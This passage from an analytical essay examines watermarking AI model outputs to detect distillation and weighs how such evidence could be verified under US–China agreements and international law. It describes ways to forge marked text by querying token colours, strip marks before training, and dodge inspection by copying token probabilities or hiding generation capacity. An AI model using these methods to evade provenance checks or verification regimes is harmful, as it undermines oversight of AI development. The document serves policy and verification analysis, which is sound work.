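The distillers also used resellers, which makes it harder to mark one suspect's answers. Anthropic describes a proxy network that ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. A mark unique to one account would show only which reseller's account the text passed through, and the provider would still have to find out who bought the text.

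Honest customers bear some of the risk, because a company that sends many similar questions for legitimate reasons can look like a distiller. SecureWorld observes that heavy users may now wonder whether they are secretly getting worse answers. The advisory recommends that providers tell safety researchers and outside evaluators, but not suspected distillers, when they change a model in this way. A light watermark on all answers avoids the problem, because the provider doesn't have to guess which customers are dishonest.

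### Why a positive test might stay secret

A provider could have found its mark in a rival's model and not disclosed it. No provider has said it did this, and the reasons for secrecy given here are inferences from what a provider would gain or lose by disclosing the result.

One reason to keep a test private is that publishing it warns the distiller. MiniMax's campaign was still running when Anthropic detected it, so Anthropic could watch how the company responded to a new Claude model. Publishing a test would have ended that and prompted every other distiller to start paraphrasing. Publishing a canary does even more harm, because the canary can't be used again. A watermark's owner has a similar worry about disclosing the key.

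Publishing evidence from a mark also brings little legal benefit. Caixin Global's *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds* (2026) quotes a Chinese intellectual property specialist as saying that American companies have lobbied instead of suing because neither country's law gives them a clear basis for a claim. A company that wants new export controls or sanctions has to persuade its own government, which has so far accepted evidence from account data. The company gains little by adding a statistical argument that the accused can dispute, for instance by pointing out that marked text can reach a model by innocent routes.

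Once the provider publishes a result, people will also ask about the tests it didn't publish. If it tested models from six companies and found its mark in one, the other five would cite their negative results in their defence, even though a negative test is weak evidence of innocence. And the provider would have to tell its customers, if it hasn't already, that it marks the text they pay for.

But a provider that ran the test and found nothing would be just as quiet, and so would one that never ran it. Never running the test is probably the most common case, since few of the alleged teachers' answers seem to have carried a mark. The silence so far is therefore weak evidence about whether the accused companies trained on American models' text. The first real opportunity to test will come with students of the newer Claude models, whose answers do carry a watermark.

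## How could the accused check the result without trusting the accuser?

If Anthropic or Google announced that it had found its watermark in a Chinese company's model, the Chinese government would have little reason to believe it. The accuser holds the watermark's key, chooses the questions, runs the software and reports the result. It could have picked a key that happens to fit the model's replies, tested a doctored copy of the model, or made up the result.

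A suitable procedure could rule out most of these possibilities. If the suspect model is open and the owner is willing to give up the key afterwards, anyone with enough computing power could repeat the whole test. Checking is harder if the model is closed or the key is still in use. The five steps below combine known techniques, several of them published separately, but they are not an established protocol.

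### Step 1: Commit to the key

Before serving any marked text, the owner publishes a cryptographic commitment to the key. The simplest kind is a hash of the key. Nobody can work out the key from the hash, and the owner can't later find a different key with the same hash. When the owner reveals the key, anyone can hash it and compare the result with the published hash. The publication date has to be beyond dispute, so the owner might print the hash in newspapers in several countries.

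Committing to a key before collecting the suspect's replies removes the suspicion that the accuser searched for a key to fit them. The accuser also has to say how many keys it has committed to. Otherwise it could commit to millions and reveal only the one that happens to fit best.

Some tests for marked text use such commitments. *VOW* (Luan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) requires the owner to publish a signed record before using the key. The record fixes the key, the way of splitting text into tokens, the window size, the green share, the rule for repeated tokens, the statistical test and the threshold. *PVMark* (Duan, Xiang and Zhang, 2025) uses a hash as the commitment, partly so that an owner can't disown harmful text by testing it with the wrong key.

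A commitment doesn't show that the owner drew the key at random. Before committing, the owner could try millions of keys on text from the rival's current chatbot and keep the one with the highest count. The rival's next model will probably use many of the same phrases, so it could score too high without being trained on marked text. To prevent this, the owner can commit to a secret number, wait for a public random number such as a national lottery result, and use a hash of the two as the key. The owner then can't choose the key, and it stays secret from outsiders.

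### Step 2: Fix the test

Before anyone runs the test, the accuser publishes the number of tokens, the threshold, the list of models to test and the rule for choosing questions. This stops the accuser from running many tests and reporting only the most favorable result.

A developer who sees the questions early can change how a closed model answers them, so the tester can publish a hash of the list and reveal the questions only after collecting the replies. If neither side trusts the other to choose the questions, each can commit to a random number. Both then reveal their numbers, and the sum selects questions from a large public pool. If the model is open and has already been released, the questions can be public from the start.

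### Step 3: Identify the model

An open model is a set of files, and the accuser publishes a hash of the files it tested. Changing a single number in the files changes the hash. If the published hash matches the hash of the files the accused released, the accuser can't have tested a different model or secretly fine-tuned this one on marked text first.

The test description also has to specify the software and its settings, because rounding differences between machines can occasionally change which token ranks first. Two honest testers may therefore disagree about a few of the 225,000 tokens, but this hardly matters when the excess is 1,125, as in the running example.

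The tester can't hash the files of a closed model, so the accused can deny that the replies came from its model, and the accuser can suspect the accused of passing the test questions to a model that wasn't trained on the accuser's text. Luan and colleagues point out that customers of closed services can't tell when a provider substitutes a weaker model. Several independent organisations could buy their own replies through ordinary accounts, which would make it hard for the accuser to invent any. The provider could also sign its replies cryptographically, which would prove who sent them but not which model wrote them.

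Substitution can easily hide a mark but seems unlikely to create one. A positive result from replies that several parties collected would therefore still be some evidence of training on the marked text, but a negative result would be weaker evidence than usual.

The accused might offer its training records instead. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) shows that a developer can forge a log in which the same model appears to have been trained without a particular text. Forging a log that leaves out a hundred thousand answers may be much harder, but the accused's own records can't prove by themselves that it didn't train on the accuser's text.

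### Step 4: Rank the key among decoys

The tester counts green tokens in the suspect's output under the real key and under 9,999 decoy keys, then ranks the 10,000 counts from highest to lowest. The p-value is the real key's rank divided by 10,000, so first place gives a p-value of 1 in 10,000. Chang and colleagues' test also derived the p-value from the rank, using 999 decoys. Anyone who has all the keys, including the accused, can recompute the result.

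In the running example, the real key gives 57,375 green tokens. The best of 9,999 random keys would typically give about 57,040, so the real key would almost certainly rank first.

The decoys must come from the same random procedure as the key, as Zhang and colleagues require for planted text. The tester can generate them from another public random number, drawn after everything else is fixed, so that neither side can choose the decoys.

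Keeping text marked with the real key out of the prompts, to prevent copying, rules out the usual form of reading mode. There are two ways around this:

- **Unmarked text.** The student reads unmarked answers to the same questions. A 7-billion-parameter model needs about half an hour to read 225,000 tokens at the speed that Sander and colleagues reported, and the tester then recounts the same predictions under every key. The student would probably meet fewer of the windows in which it learned the mark, so the trace would be weaker.
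- **Separate text for every key.** The teacher writes a set of answers under each of the 10,000 keys, and the student reads them all. This treats the keys equally but takes about 4,500 hours on a single graphics processor.

Recounting is fast only if the scheme decides each token's colour separately. The original green-list program shuffles the whole vocabulary for every window, which would be slow to repeat under 10,000 keys. VOW and PVMark instead calculate one number from the key, the window and the token, and count the token as green if the number is below a threshold.

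A p-value of 1 in 10,000 is modest evidence, especially if the accuser has tested several models. As with planted strings, a second draw lowers the smallest p-value the test can give. If the owner used one key in spring and another in autumn, and each ranked first among its own 9,999 decoys, the chance of both doing so by luck would be 1 in 100 million.

### Step 5: Test known models blind

The tester also runs the test on models whose training history is known, without being told which model is which. Someone else, perhaps the accused, mixes in the suspect model and numbers them all. The tester should receive only the models' output, because the model files would reveal their identities.

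Innocent models are easy to find, because a model released before the owner generated the key can't have trained on text marked with it. Among these, older versions of the accused's model are especially useful, since they probably share its vocabulary and style. If they also score high, either the software is faulty or someone rigged the key.

Someone has to make the marked models by fine-tuning a few of these older versions on marked answers. The marked models show whether the test can find the mark in this kind of model at all. With ten marked and ten unmarked models, a tester who knows there are ten of each but only guesses has a 1 in 184,756 chance of sorting all twenty correctly.

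The nearest published precedent is Xu and colleagues' comparison of marked and unmarked student models, though they describe no blinding. The share of unmarked models with a p-value below any threshold they set was no higher than the threshold itself. Controls like these check the method and the software, but they are too few to confirm a very low false-positive rate.

### Marked text planted to incriminate

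These steps can show that a model was trained on text marked with a particular key, but not where the owner used that key. Luan and colleagues similarly say that a positive result in their test of texts points to the owner's model only if nobody uses the key elsewhere.

An accuser who wanted to incriminate a rival could watermark a few million tokens of programming advice and post them where the rival's web crawler would collect them. The test would correctly find the watermark in the rival's model. Testing newer models from uninvolved developers would help expose this, because any trained on the same pages might carry the watermark too. It wouldn't help if the accuser had slipped the text into a dataset that only the rival bought.

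### The cost of showing the key

Other people can recount the green tokens only if they have the key. If the owner keeps the key secret, the accused has to trust the owner's count. But once the key is public, distillers can replace green tokens in the answers they have collected, and anyone can write marked text. Fairoze, Garg and colleagues (2023) warn in *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models* that an attacker could then produce large amounts of marked text to make the detector unreliable. Duan, Xiang and Zhang describe the same dilemma in court, where an owner may have to hand its key to a third party that could leak it.

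| Remedy | Who learns the key | Does it work for a mark inherited by a model? |
|---|---|---|
| Reveal old keys | Everyone, after a delay | Yes, with existing tests |
| Neutral laboratory | The laboratory | Yes, with existing tests |
| Joint computation | Only the owner | Probably, but the published trials used marked text |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Only the owner | Probably, but the published trials used marked text |
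| Hidden digital signature | Only the owner | No, unless the model copies long passages |

### Revealing keys after they retire

The owner can change the key every few months and reveal each one once it is out of use and the suspect model has been released. Text that someone marks with a revealed key can't have influenced a model whose hash was recorded before the reveal. The accused can then rerun every step, from the commitment to the final rank, with its own staff and computers. The accused may have to wait months after the accusation, though, and the owner can no longer rely on that key against models trained later.

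Changing keys also weakens the evidence for each key. Suppose a distiller collects answers evenly over a year in which the owner uses four keys. If the excess of green tokens is proportional to the marked share of the training data, each key leaves a quarter of the excess that a single key would have. The tester can combine the results for all four keys, but still needs four times as many tokens to get equally strong evidence.

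The closest experiment is in TextSeal, which used two keys. The watermark still carried over to the student model, but one key governed about 90% of the tokens, so the split between the keys was very uneven.

Giving every customer a separate key would split the mark much further, since the alleged campaigns against Claude used about 24,000 accounts. The owner could instead encode the account number in the watermark, like the messages that Sander and colleagues recovered from student models. *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024) defines watermarks of this type that use one secret key both to embed and to extract every message.

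### A neutral laboratory

A laboratory that both sides trusted could receive the key, run the test and publish only the ranks. It would need no new methods, because it would use tests that researchers have already run on student models. This would also work for a closed model if the developer let the laboratory load the model's files.

Such a laboratory is hard to find. *DHMark* (2026) explains that, for watermarks in general, giving a third party the key may enable forgery or removal, while a third party that sends text to the owner's detector has to trust the owner. In a dispute between an American company and the Chinese government, a laboratory in a third country would also have to protect the key from American and Chinese intelligence services. The commitment does limit how far the laboratory can cheat when testing an open model, since anyone can repeat its count once the key is retired.

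### Computing the count together

VOW lets two parties test a text while one keeps the key and the other keeps the text. For each pair of window and token, they do the following:

1. The tester turns the pair into a number H with a public hash function, raises it to a random secret power r, and sends the result to the owner.
2. The owner raises that result to the power k, where k is the key, and returns it with a proof that k matches the published record.
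3. The tester removes r, which leaves H to the power k. A hash of this gives the number that decides whether the token is green.

The arithmetic uses a number system in which nobody can feasibly work out k from the result. The owner learns how many pairs the tester submitted but not what they were. The owner can refuse to answer, but the tester would notice a false answer. The tester also keeps a record that others can check later without the key.

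At a p-value threshold of 10⁻⁵, Luan and colleagues detected 99.4% of marked 200-token passages and wrongly flagged 6 out of a million unmarked texts. Checking 500 tokens took 0.06 seconds, not counting network delays. If the time grows in proportion to length, 225,000 tokens would take about half a minute.

The experiments covered only texts. But a test of a student model also depends on which pairs are green, so the accused could submit pairs from its own model's output. The decoy keys can be public, so only the count under the real key needs this protection. If the model is open, others can rerun it to confirm that the accused submitted the right pairs.

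However, the tester learns the colour of every pair, and Luan and colleagues show how to forge marked text with this information. The forger has an ordinary language model propose two candidates for the next token, queries their colours in turn, and takes the first green one, or the likelier one if both are red. If half of all tokens are green, this produces text that is 75% green, using an average of 1.5 queries per token. An accused developer could also use the colours to clean its training data. The owner would have to limit queries, and the colours of 225,000 pairs are already a lot to reveal while the key is in use.

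### Proving the count without showing the key

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the secret behind it. In PVMark, the statement is that the committed key gives a certain number of green tokens in a given text. Readers see the text, the count and the proof, and calculate the score themselves. Unlike with VOW, they don't learn the colour of any particular token. The owner should still limit how many counts it proves, because the counts for two texts that differ in one pair would reveal that pair's colour.

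For 2,000 tokens, preparing the proof took about 30 seconds with the green-list watermark and 175 seconds with SynthID. Checking it took no more than two seconds. At the same rates, preparing a proof for 225,000 tokens would take the owner about an hour with the green-list watermark and five and a half hours with SynthID.

The owner has to plan for this in advance. Duan, Xiang and Zhang replaced the watermarks' usual random number generators with hash functions that suit such proofs, and the teacher has to use the same functions when generating text. Their method therefore wouldn't cover answers that Gemini has already watermarked with ordinary SynthID.

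Their trials also used marked text and no student models. Extending the method to an open model looks straightforward, since anyone can generate the suspect model's output from the published files and the proof has to cover only the count. With a closed model, the proof would show that the accuser counted correctly, but not that the text came from the suspect model.

### Watermarks that anyone can check

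Fairoze and colleagues' watermark is a hidden digital signature that only the holder of a secret key can create but anyone can check with a public key. The teacher writes a short passage and signs a hash of it. It then hides the signature in the text that follows, one bit per block of tokens. To encode each bit, it regenerates the block until the block's hash matches the bit.

This design can't detect distillation unless the student model repeats a long passage of marked text word for word. To make the watermark secure against forgery, Fairoze and colleagues require that someone who has seen many genuine marked texts still can't write a new one that passes the test without copying a long enough stretch from a genuine text. A student model trained on marked texts is in the same position, so the new text it writes won't pass the test either.

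In Luan and colleagues' tests, the signature needed about 1,000 tokens, and few student models are likely to repeat a passage that long. Adding the signature also cut the share of school mathematics problems that a small teacher model solved from 81% to 1.4%.

*An Unforgeable Publicly Verifiable Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) instead publishes a detector that is meant to keep the key hard to recover, using a separate neural network from the one that marks the text. Duan, Xiang and Zhang object that an attacker could train another network to reverse the detector if the window is short, and short windows leave the strongest traces in students. Luan and colleagues found that the detector flagged 1,748 of a million unmarked texts at its standard setting. It gives no p-value, so a tester looking for a faint trace in a student would need to compare that student with many innocent models.

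*DHMark* adds that a public test proves little about a text's origin if it also lets people create marked text. A watermark that passes into student models has a similar problem even if its key stays secret, because those models produce faintly marked text without needing the key.

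## What could such a test prove under an agreement between states?

A test that both governments accepted could prove that a model was trained on text marked with a particular key. This could help under two kinds of treaty, neither of which exists. If a treaty forbade training on another country's model outputs without permission, the result would be useful evidence, though it wouldn't prove that a state had broken the treaty. If a treaty limited the training of powerful models, the test would help only if inspectors controlled the marking, because the suspected state would own both the model that wrote the text and the model trained on it.

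### What governments have proposed

No treaty or official proposal appears to forbid training on another country's model outputs. The American measures are domestic. According to Uren, the White House promised in its April 2026 memorandum to share information about distillation, help companies coordinate, develop best practices and "explore a range of measures" to hold distillers accountable. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026) describes a bill before the U.S. Congress that would require assessments of distillation campaigns, create a public list of those responsible and authorise sanctions. The bill treats training as legitimate if it follows the model owner's terms. A treaty with that definition would make a company's terms of service, which it can rewrite at any time, an obligation between states.

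Two existing commitments come close to covering the training of one model on another's text. In 2015, Presidents Obama and Xi each promised that their government would not "conduct or knowingly support" hacking to steal trade secrets for commercial gain. That promise was political, and it's doubtful that buying a chatbot's answers under a false name counts as hacking. The World Trade Organization's TRIPS agreement requires members to protect trade secrets, which might cover a teacher model's hidden reasoning but is unlikely to cover answers sold to the public.

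The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters report, describes a meeting in Chengdu in July 2026 at which American officials warned Chinese regulators that some collection of model outputs could amount to intellectual-property theft. The Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against theft, but made no concrete commitments. According to one of Reuters' sources, Chinese developers have since asked their regulator how to distinguish ordinary use of foreign models from organised collection. The regulator's answer would be the closest thing to a Chinese definition of the offence.

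The formal US-China dialogue on AI has other aims. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed the system to Chinese officials in New York on 20 September. Days later, the two governments agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that was to meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* lists its aims as preventing misunderstandings, sharing good practice in testing advanced models, keeping human judgment in control and setting up an alert channel for serious incidents. Experts quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected a way to report incidents, not comprehensive rules for AI.

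Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks contains this agreement. It's unclear whether the dialogue held a separate round in November. The presidents are next due to meet at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

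A limit on training seems further off. According to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, Trump told Fox News that he and Xi both want regulations. But Trump has also said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation". The proposals for such a limit have come from researchers. In 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, published a draft treaty that would cap the computation in each training run while leaving existing models in use.

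### A ban on training without permission

Suppose the two countries agree to bar their companies from training on the output of each other's models without the owner's permission. A Chinese company then releases an open model. An American model owner reveals two retired keys, one from spring and one from autumn, and each ranks first among 10,000 keys when both sides run the test.

| What the accuser has to establish | What the test contributes | What else the accuser needs |
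|---|---|---|
| Marked text was in the training data | Strong evidence | Little, if both sides followed the procedure |
| The text came from the American model | It identifies the key | Evidence that nobody else marked text with that key |
| The training happened after the treaty took effect | Proof, if the owner first used the key after that date | Otherwise, training logs |
| The company had no permission | Nothing | Licences, contracts and the terms in force at the time |
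| The company knew where the text came from | Very little | Purchase records, account data, messages or testimony |

A mark's one advantage over most other evidence is that it can help show when training took place. A treaty would probably not punish training from before it began, so a company could claim that its model learned from American text years ago. Finding a mark whose key didn't exist at that time would disprove the claim.

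Permission and knowledge are harder to prove, because companies can get the text from people who obtained it legitimately. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) describes developers buying chat logs from other services that run on American models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's select committee on China, found that American firms help supply the data that trains Chinese models. Whether a company that bought such data had broken the treaty would depend on whether the treaty forbade the training itself or only the unauthorised collection.

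In some cases a test would be unnecessary because the developer has already supplied the evidence by publishing how it trained its model. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents. In one paper, from 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University describe selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and using them to help build 10,750 training examples for a version of Alibaba's Qwen. Under a treaty, developers might quickly stop publishing such details.

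The rule would bind American companies too. According to the South China Morning Post, as relayed by Tom's Hardware, the American company Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, among other models, to generate early training data for its Inkling model. But Moonshot would struggle to detect this with a watermark, because others can download its models and run them without one. The test would therefore serve owners of closed models, most of whom are American, much better than owners of open ones. Chinese negotiators would probably notice this, and they could also ask whether a licence to download a model includes permission to train on its output. If Moonshot's licence does, what Thinking Machines did might be legal.

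### A limit on training while services keep running

A treaty that caps training but allows commercial use leaves a gap, because part of the work of making a model consists of running another one. The usual rule of thumb is that generating a token takes about two arithmetic operations for each of the model's parameters, and training on a token takes about six. Suppose a teacher with 100 billion parameters writes a trillion tokens, and a student with 30 billion parameters trains on them once:

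- Generation: 2 × 100 billion × 1 trillion = 2 × 10²³ operations
- Training: 6 × 30 billion × 1 trillion = 1.8 × 10²³ operations

Slightly more than half the computation looks like ordinary service to customers. A chatbot company that writes 100 billion tokens a day for customers could produce the whole training set in 200 days by diverting 5% of its capacity. Inspectors who watched only for large training runs would see about half the computation, and perhaps none if the student model stayed under the cap.

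A watermark in the service's text could reveal a student model that learned from it, but under an agreement between states, the suspect runs the teacher model and so controls the watermark. In an ordinary dispute over distillation, the teacher's owner wants the mark to be there and the distiller can't turn it off. Under an agreement, one company, or two companies under one government, may be both owner and distiller. They can mark the text sent to customers but not the text sent to the student. They also hold the key, so they can remove the mark from text before training.

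Inspectors then learn almost nothing from testing the student model, because a cheating developer would make sure the result was negative, and the test would mainly catch careless developers.

### Marking under inspection

There are two ways around this. An outside party can apply the mark, or inspectors can confirm that the company did.

To apply the mark themselves, inspectors would have to control the last step of text generation. The company's computers would calculate the probabilities for each token and pass them to a sealed device, which would choose the token using a key unknown to the company and return it. But the company could still copy the probabilities before they reached the device and sample unmarked text from them. A student model would also learn more from those probabilities than from the text. To prevent such copying from being useful outside, the device would have to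 be the only way for data to leave the building, and the inspectors would then be relying more on control of the building than on the watermark.

Confirming that the watermark was switched on is less intrusive. The company would record each prompt, the random seed and a hash of the answer. Inspectors would pick records at random, rerun the same model with watermarking on and compare the results. If 1% of the recorded answers had been unmarked, a random sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Checking the texts directly for the watermark would be easier but less reliable, because short answers and computer code can look unmarked even when the watermarking was working properly.

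To look for answers the company didn't record, inspectors could compare the recorded work with what the chips were capable of. If the machines in a data centre could have written 100 billion tokens in a day and the log accounts for 80 billion, inspectors would ask about the other 20 billion. The machines may simply have been idle, so inspectors would also need power readings or records from the chips. If the company hid only 5%, the gap would be hard to distinguish from an ordinary dip in use.

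This kind of accounting is the main subject of the literature on verifying AI agreements, and watermarks are not central to it. Shavit (2023), in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes that chips occasionally store a fingerprint of the model they are training, while the developer keeps a transcript of the training run, including the data. Inspectors later sample some chips, match the stored fingerprints to the transcript and repeat parts of the training to check that the transcript is genuine. Tracking chip ownership prevents a developer from training on secret chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) and *Verification for International AI Governance* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) cover more methods, but they too rely chiefly on chips, data centres, inspections and whistleblowers.

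Such a transcript would make a watermark far more useful. Inspectors with access to the training data could look for marked text there, where a short passage can be enough, rather than for a trace of it in the student. The company might remove the incriminating text from the transcript before handing it over, but *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes ways to check whether the declared data really produced the model. One method relies on the model briefly fitting recent training examples better than others, so checkpoints saved during training show which data it had just been trained on. Inspectors could then test the finished student as a second check if they suspected that the transcript was incomplete.

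Suppose a country has accepted a cap on training. Its largest chatbot service marks every answer with a key from an international inspectorate, and the inspectors' checks find no gaps in the marking. A small company in the same country then releases a model that seems too good for the training run the company declared. The inspectorate tests the model, and the inspectorate's key ranks first among the keys tested.

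The result shows that text from the chatbot service was in the training data. It doesn't show that the small company exceeded the cap, since a model under the cap could legally train on the same text. It also doesn't show that the service generated the text for training, since customers may have posted their answers online. The inspectorate would therefore ask the service for the accounts with the highest output and ask the small company for its data and chip records. If one account had bought a trillion tokens and published none, the explanation that customers had posted the text would look weak. The test helps the inspectors decide where to look, but they would have to prove the violation from the records.

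If the key doesn't rank first, that doesn't clear the small company. It may have rewritten the text before training on it, or trained on the output of a downloaded model that ran without a watermark in a building nobody inspected.

### From a company's conduct to a state's

A finding against a company isn't yet a finding against its government. The usual starting point is the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, which the commission, a body of legal experts under the United Nations, completed in 2001. They aren't a treaty, but international courts treat many of them as a statement of existing law. A state commits a wrongful act if the conduct breaches one of its obligations and is attributable to it. A private company's conduct normally isn't. The main exceptions are:

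- **Article 5.** The law of the state empowers the company to exercise governmental authority, and it was doing so at the time.
- **Article 8.** The company acted on the state's instructions, or under its direction or control.
- **Article 11.** The state acknowledges the conduct and adopts it as its own.

State funding alone does not make a state responsible for a developer's conduct. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice found that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the contra rebels, but declined to attribute the rebels' abuses to the United States without proof that it had effective control over the operations in which they occurred. The House Homeland Security Committee points to state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing as support for Chinese developers. It writes that developers harvested American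 outputs and, in the next sentence, that "Beijing is using stolen intelligence to close the gap". A court would want evidence connecting the developers' harvesting to the Chinese state.

There is little public evidence that the Chinese government directed the campaigns. In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI allege that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness", which falls short of direction. Reuters found that Chinese government documents encourage distillation, including in a manufacturing policy that eight agencies published in January 2026, but do not instruct companies to distil American models. China's Commerce Ministry defended distillation as a neutral technique, but that does not amount to adopting a particular company's conduct as the state's own. Even the Shanghai Jiao Tong researchers' work would be hard to attribute to the state. Their university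 is public, but writing a paper about training data is not obviously an exercise of governmental authority.

Negotiators can avoid much of this difficulty through how they word the obligation, because special rules that states agree between themselves take precedence over the commission's articles.

| The state promises | What the accuser has to prove about the state |
|---|---|
| Not to train on the other side's outputs | The company acted for the state, under one of the articles above |
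| Not to knowingly allow its companies to do so | The government knew and did nothing |
| To take reasonable measures against it | The government failed to legislate, investigate or punish |
| To ensure that it does not happen | Only that a company under its jurisdiction did it |

Awareness would matter under the second wording. There is a precedent in the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, which arose after British warships struck mines in Albanian waters. The International Court of Justice never established who had laid the mines, but it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about them and had not warned the ships. After the Chengdu meeting, the Chinese government could hardly say that nobody had told it about the alleged distillation, though hearing an allegation is not the same as knowing that it is true. A positive test, delivered with everything needed to repeat it, would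 make it much harder to claim ignorance, and that may be the most useful thing a mark could do under such a treaty.

The last wording is the easiest for the accuser, but it would be the hardest to get governments to accept, because a government that signed it would be answerable for every start-up that bought a dataset containing another model's text, even by mistake.

### How certain a court would have to be

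The International Court of Justice has no single standard of proof, but it demands stronger evidence for graver charges. In *Bosnia v. Serbia* (2007), a case about genocide, it required "fully conclusive" evidence, both for the acts and for their attribution to the state. A complaint about unlicensed training data is commercial and would probably require less proof. An accusation of secretly training a dangerous model in breach of a treaty is closer to the kind of charge for which the court would want near-certainty.

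A very small p-value can meet almost any standard of proof for ruling out coincidence. Intent and state responsibility are harder to prove. In the earlier worked example, the observer ended with a 91% probability of deliberate distillation by the company, which would win an ordinary civil case in many countries but is not fully conclusive. That figure did not cover the state's involvement.

The International Court of Justice has considered a mark of origin as evidence. In 1988 an American frigate struck a mine in the Persian Gulf, and the United States later argued that Iran had laid it. Mines found nearby carried serial numbers that matched other Iranian mines. In the *Oil Platforms* judgment of 2003, the court called this evidence "highly suggestive, but not conclusive". The serial numbers didn't settle who had laid the mine, even though they are easier to understand than a watermark result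 such as a green share of 25.5%.

The case might never reach a court. Neither the United States nor China accepts the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, so a treaty would have to name a tribunal or, more likely, leave disputes to a joint commission in which each side can block the other.

### What chemical-weapons inspectors do with a sample

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons has the same problem of convincing a government that distrusts the accuser. Its rules let an inspected state keep part of every sample for its own analysis. At least two designated laboratories analyse samples that leave the site, and they receive control samples along with the real ones. To earn and keep its designation, a laboratory must pass regular proficiency tests on samples whose contents the organisers know, and it fails if it reports a relevant chemical that isn't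 there.

Much of this would also work for models, and some of it would be easier. A chemical sample is limited and may decay, but any number of laboratories can have an identical copy of an open model. With a closed model, inspectors could collect the replies and give both sides the same set. Proficiency tests would resemble the blind tests on known models described earlier, except that laboratories would take them every year, before any accusation was made. The two governments could start by running these tests as an exercise, since their dialogue is supposed to share good practice in testing.

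Any competent laboratory can identify sarin from published reference data, but a watermark test depends on a key that the accuser supplies. Two laboratories that use the same bad key will make the same mistake, so splitting the sample between them doesn't help unless the inspectorate took part in generating the key.

Chemical analysis also doesn't establish who was responsible. After the poisoning of Sergei and Yulia Skripal in Salisbury in 2018, the organisation confirmed the British identification of the nerve agent but didn't identify its source in the published summary. Investigators got further in Syria because of an accidental mark. Sarin from the 2017 attack on Khan Shaykhun contained an unusual impurity also found in a precursor chemical from the Syrian government's stockpile. A joint investigation by the organisation and the United Nations concluded that the sarin had most likely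 been made with that precursor. It held the Syrian government responsible after combining this finding with evidence about aircraft, the bomb crater and the timing. Syria denied responsibility, and Russia rejected the findings and vetoed the renewal of the investigators' mandate.
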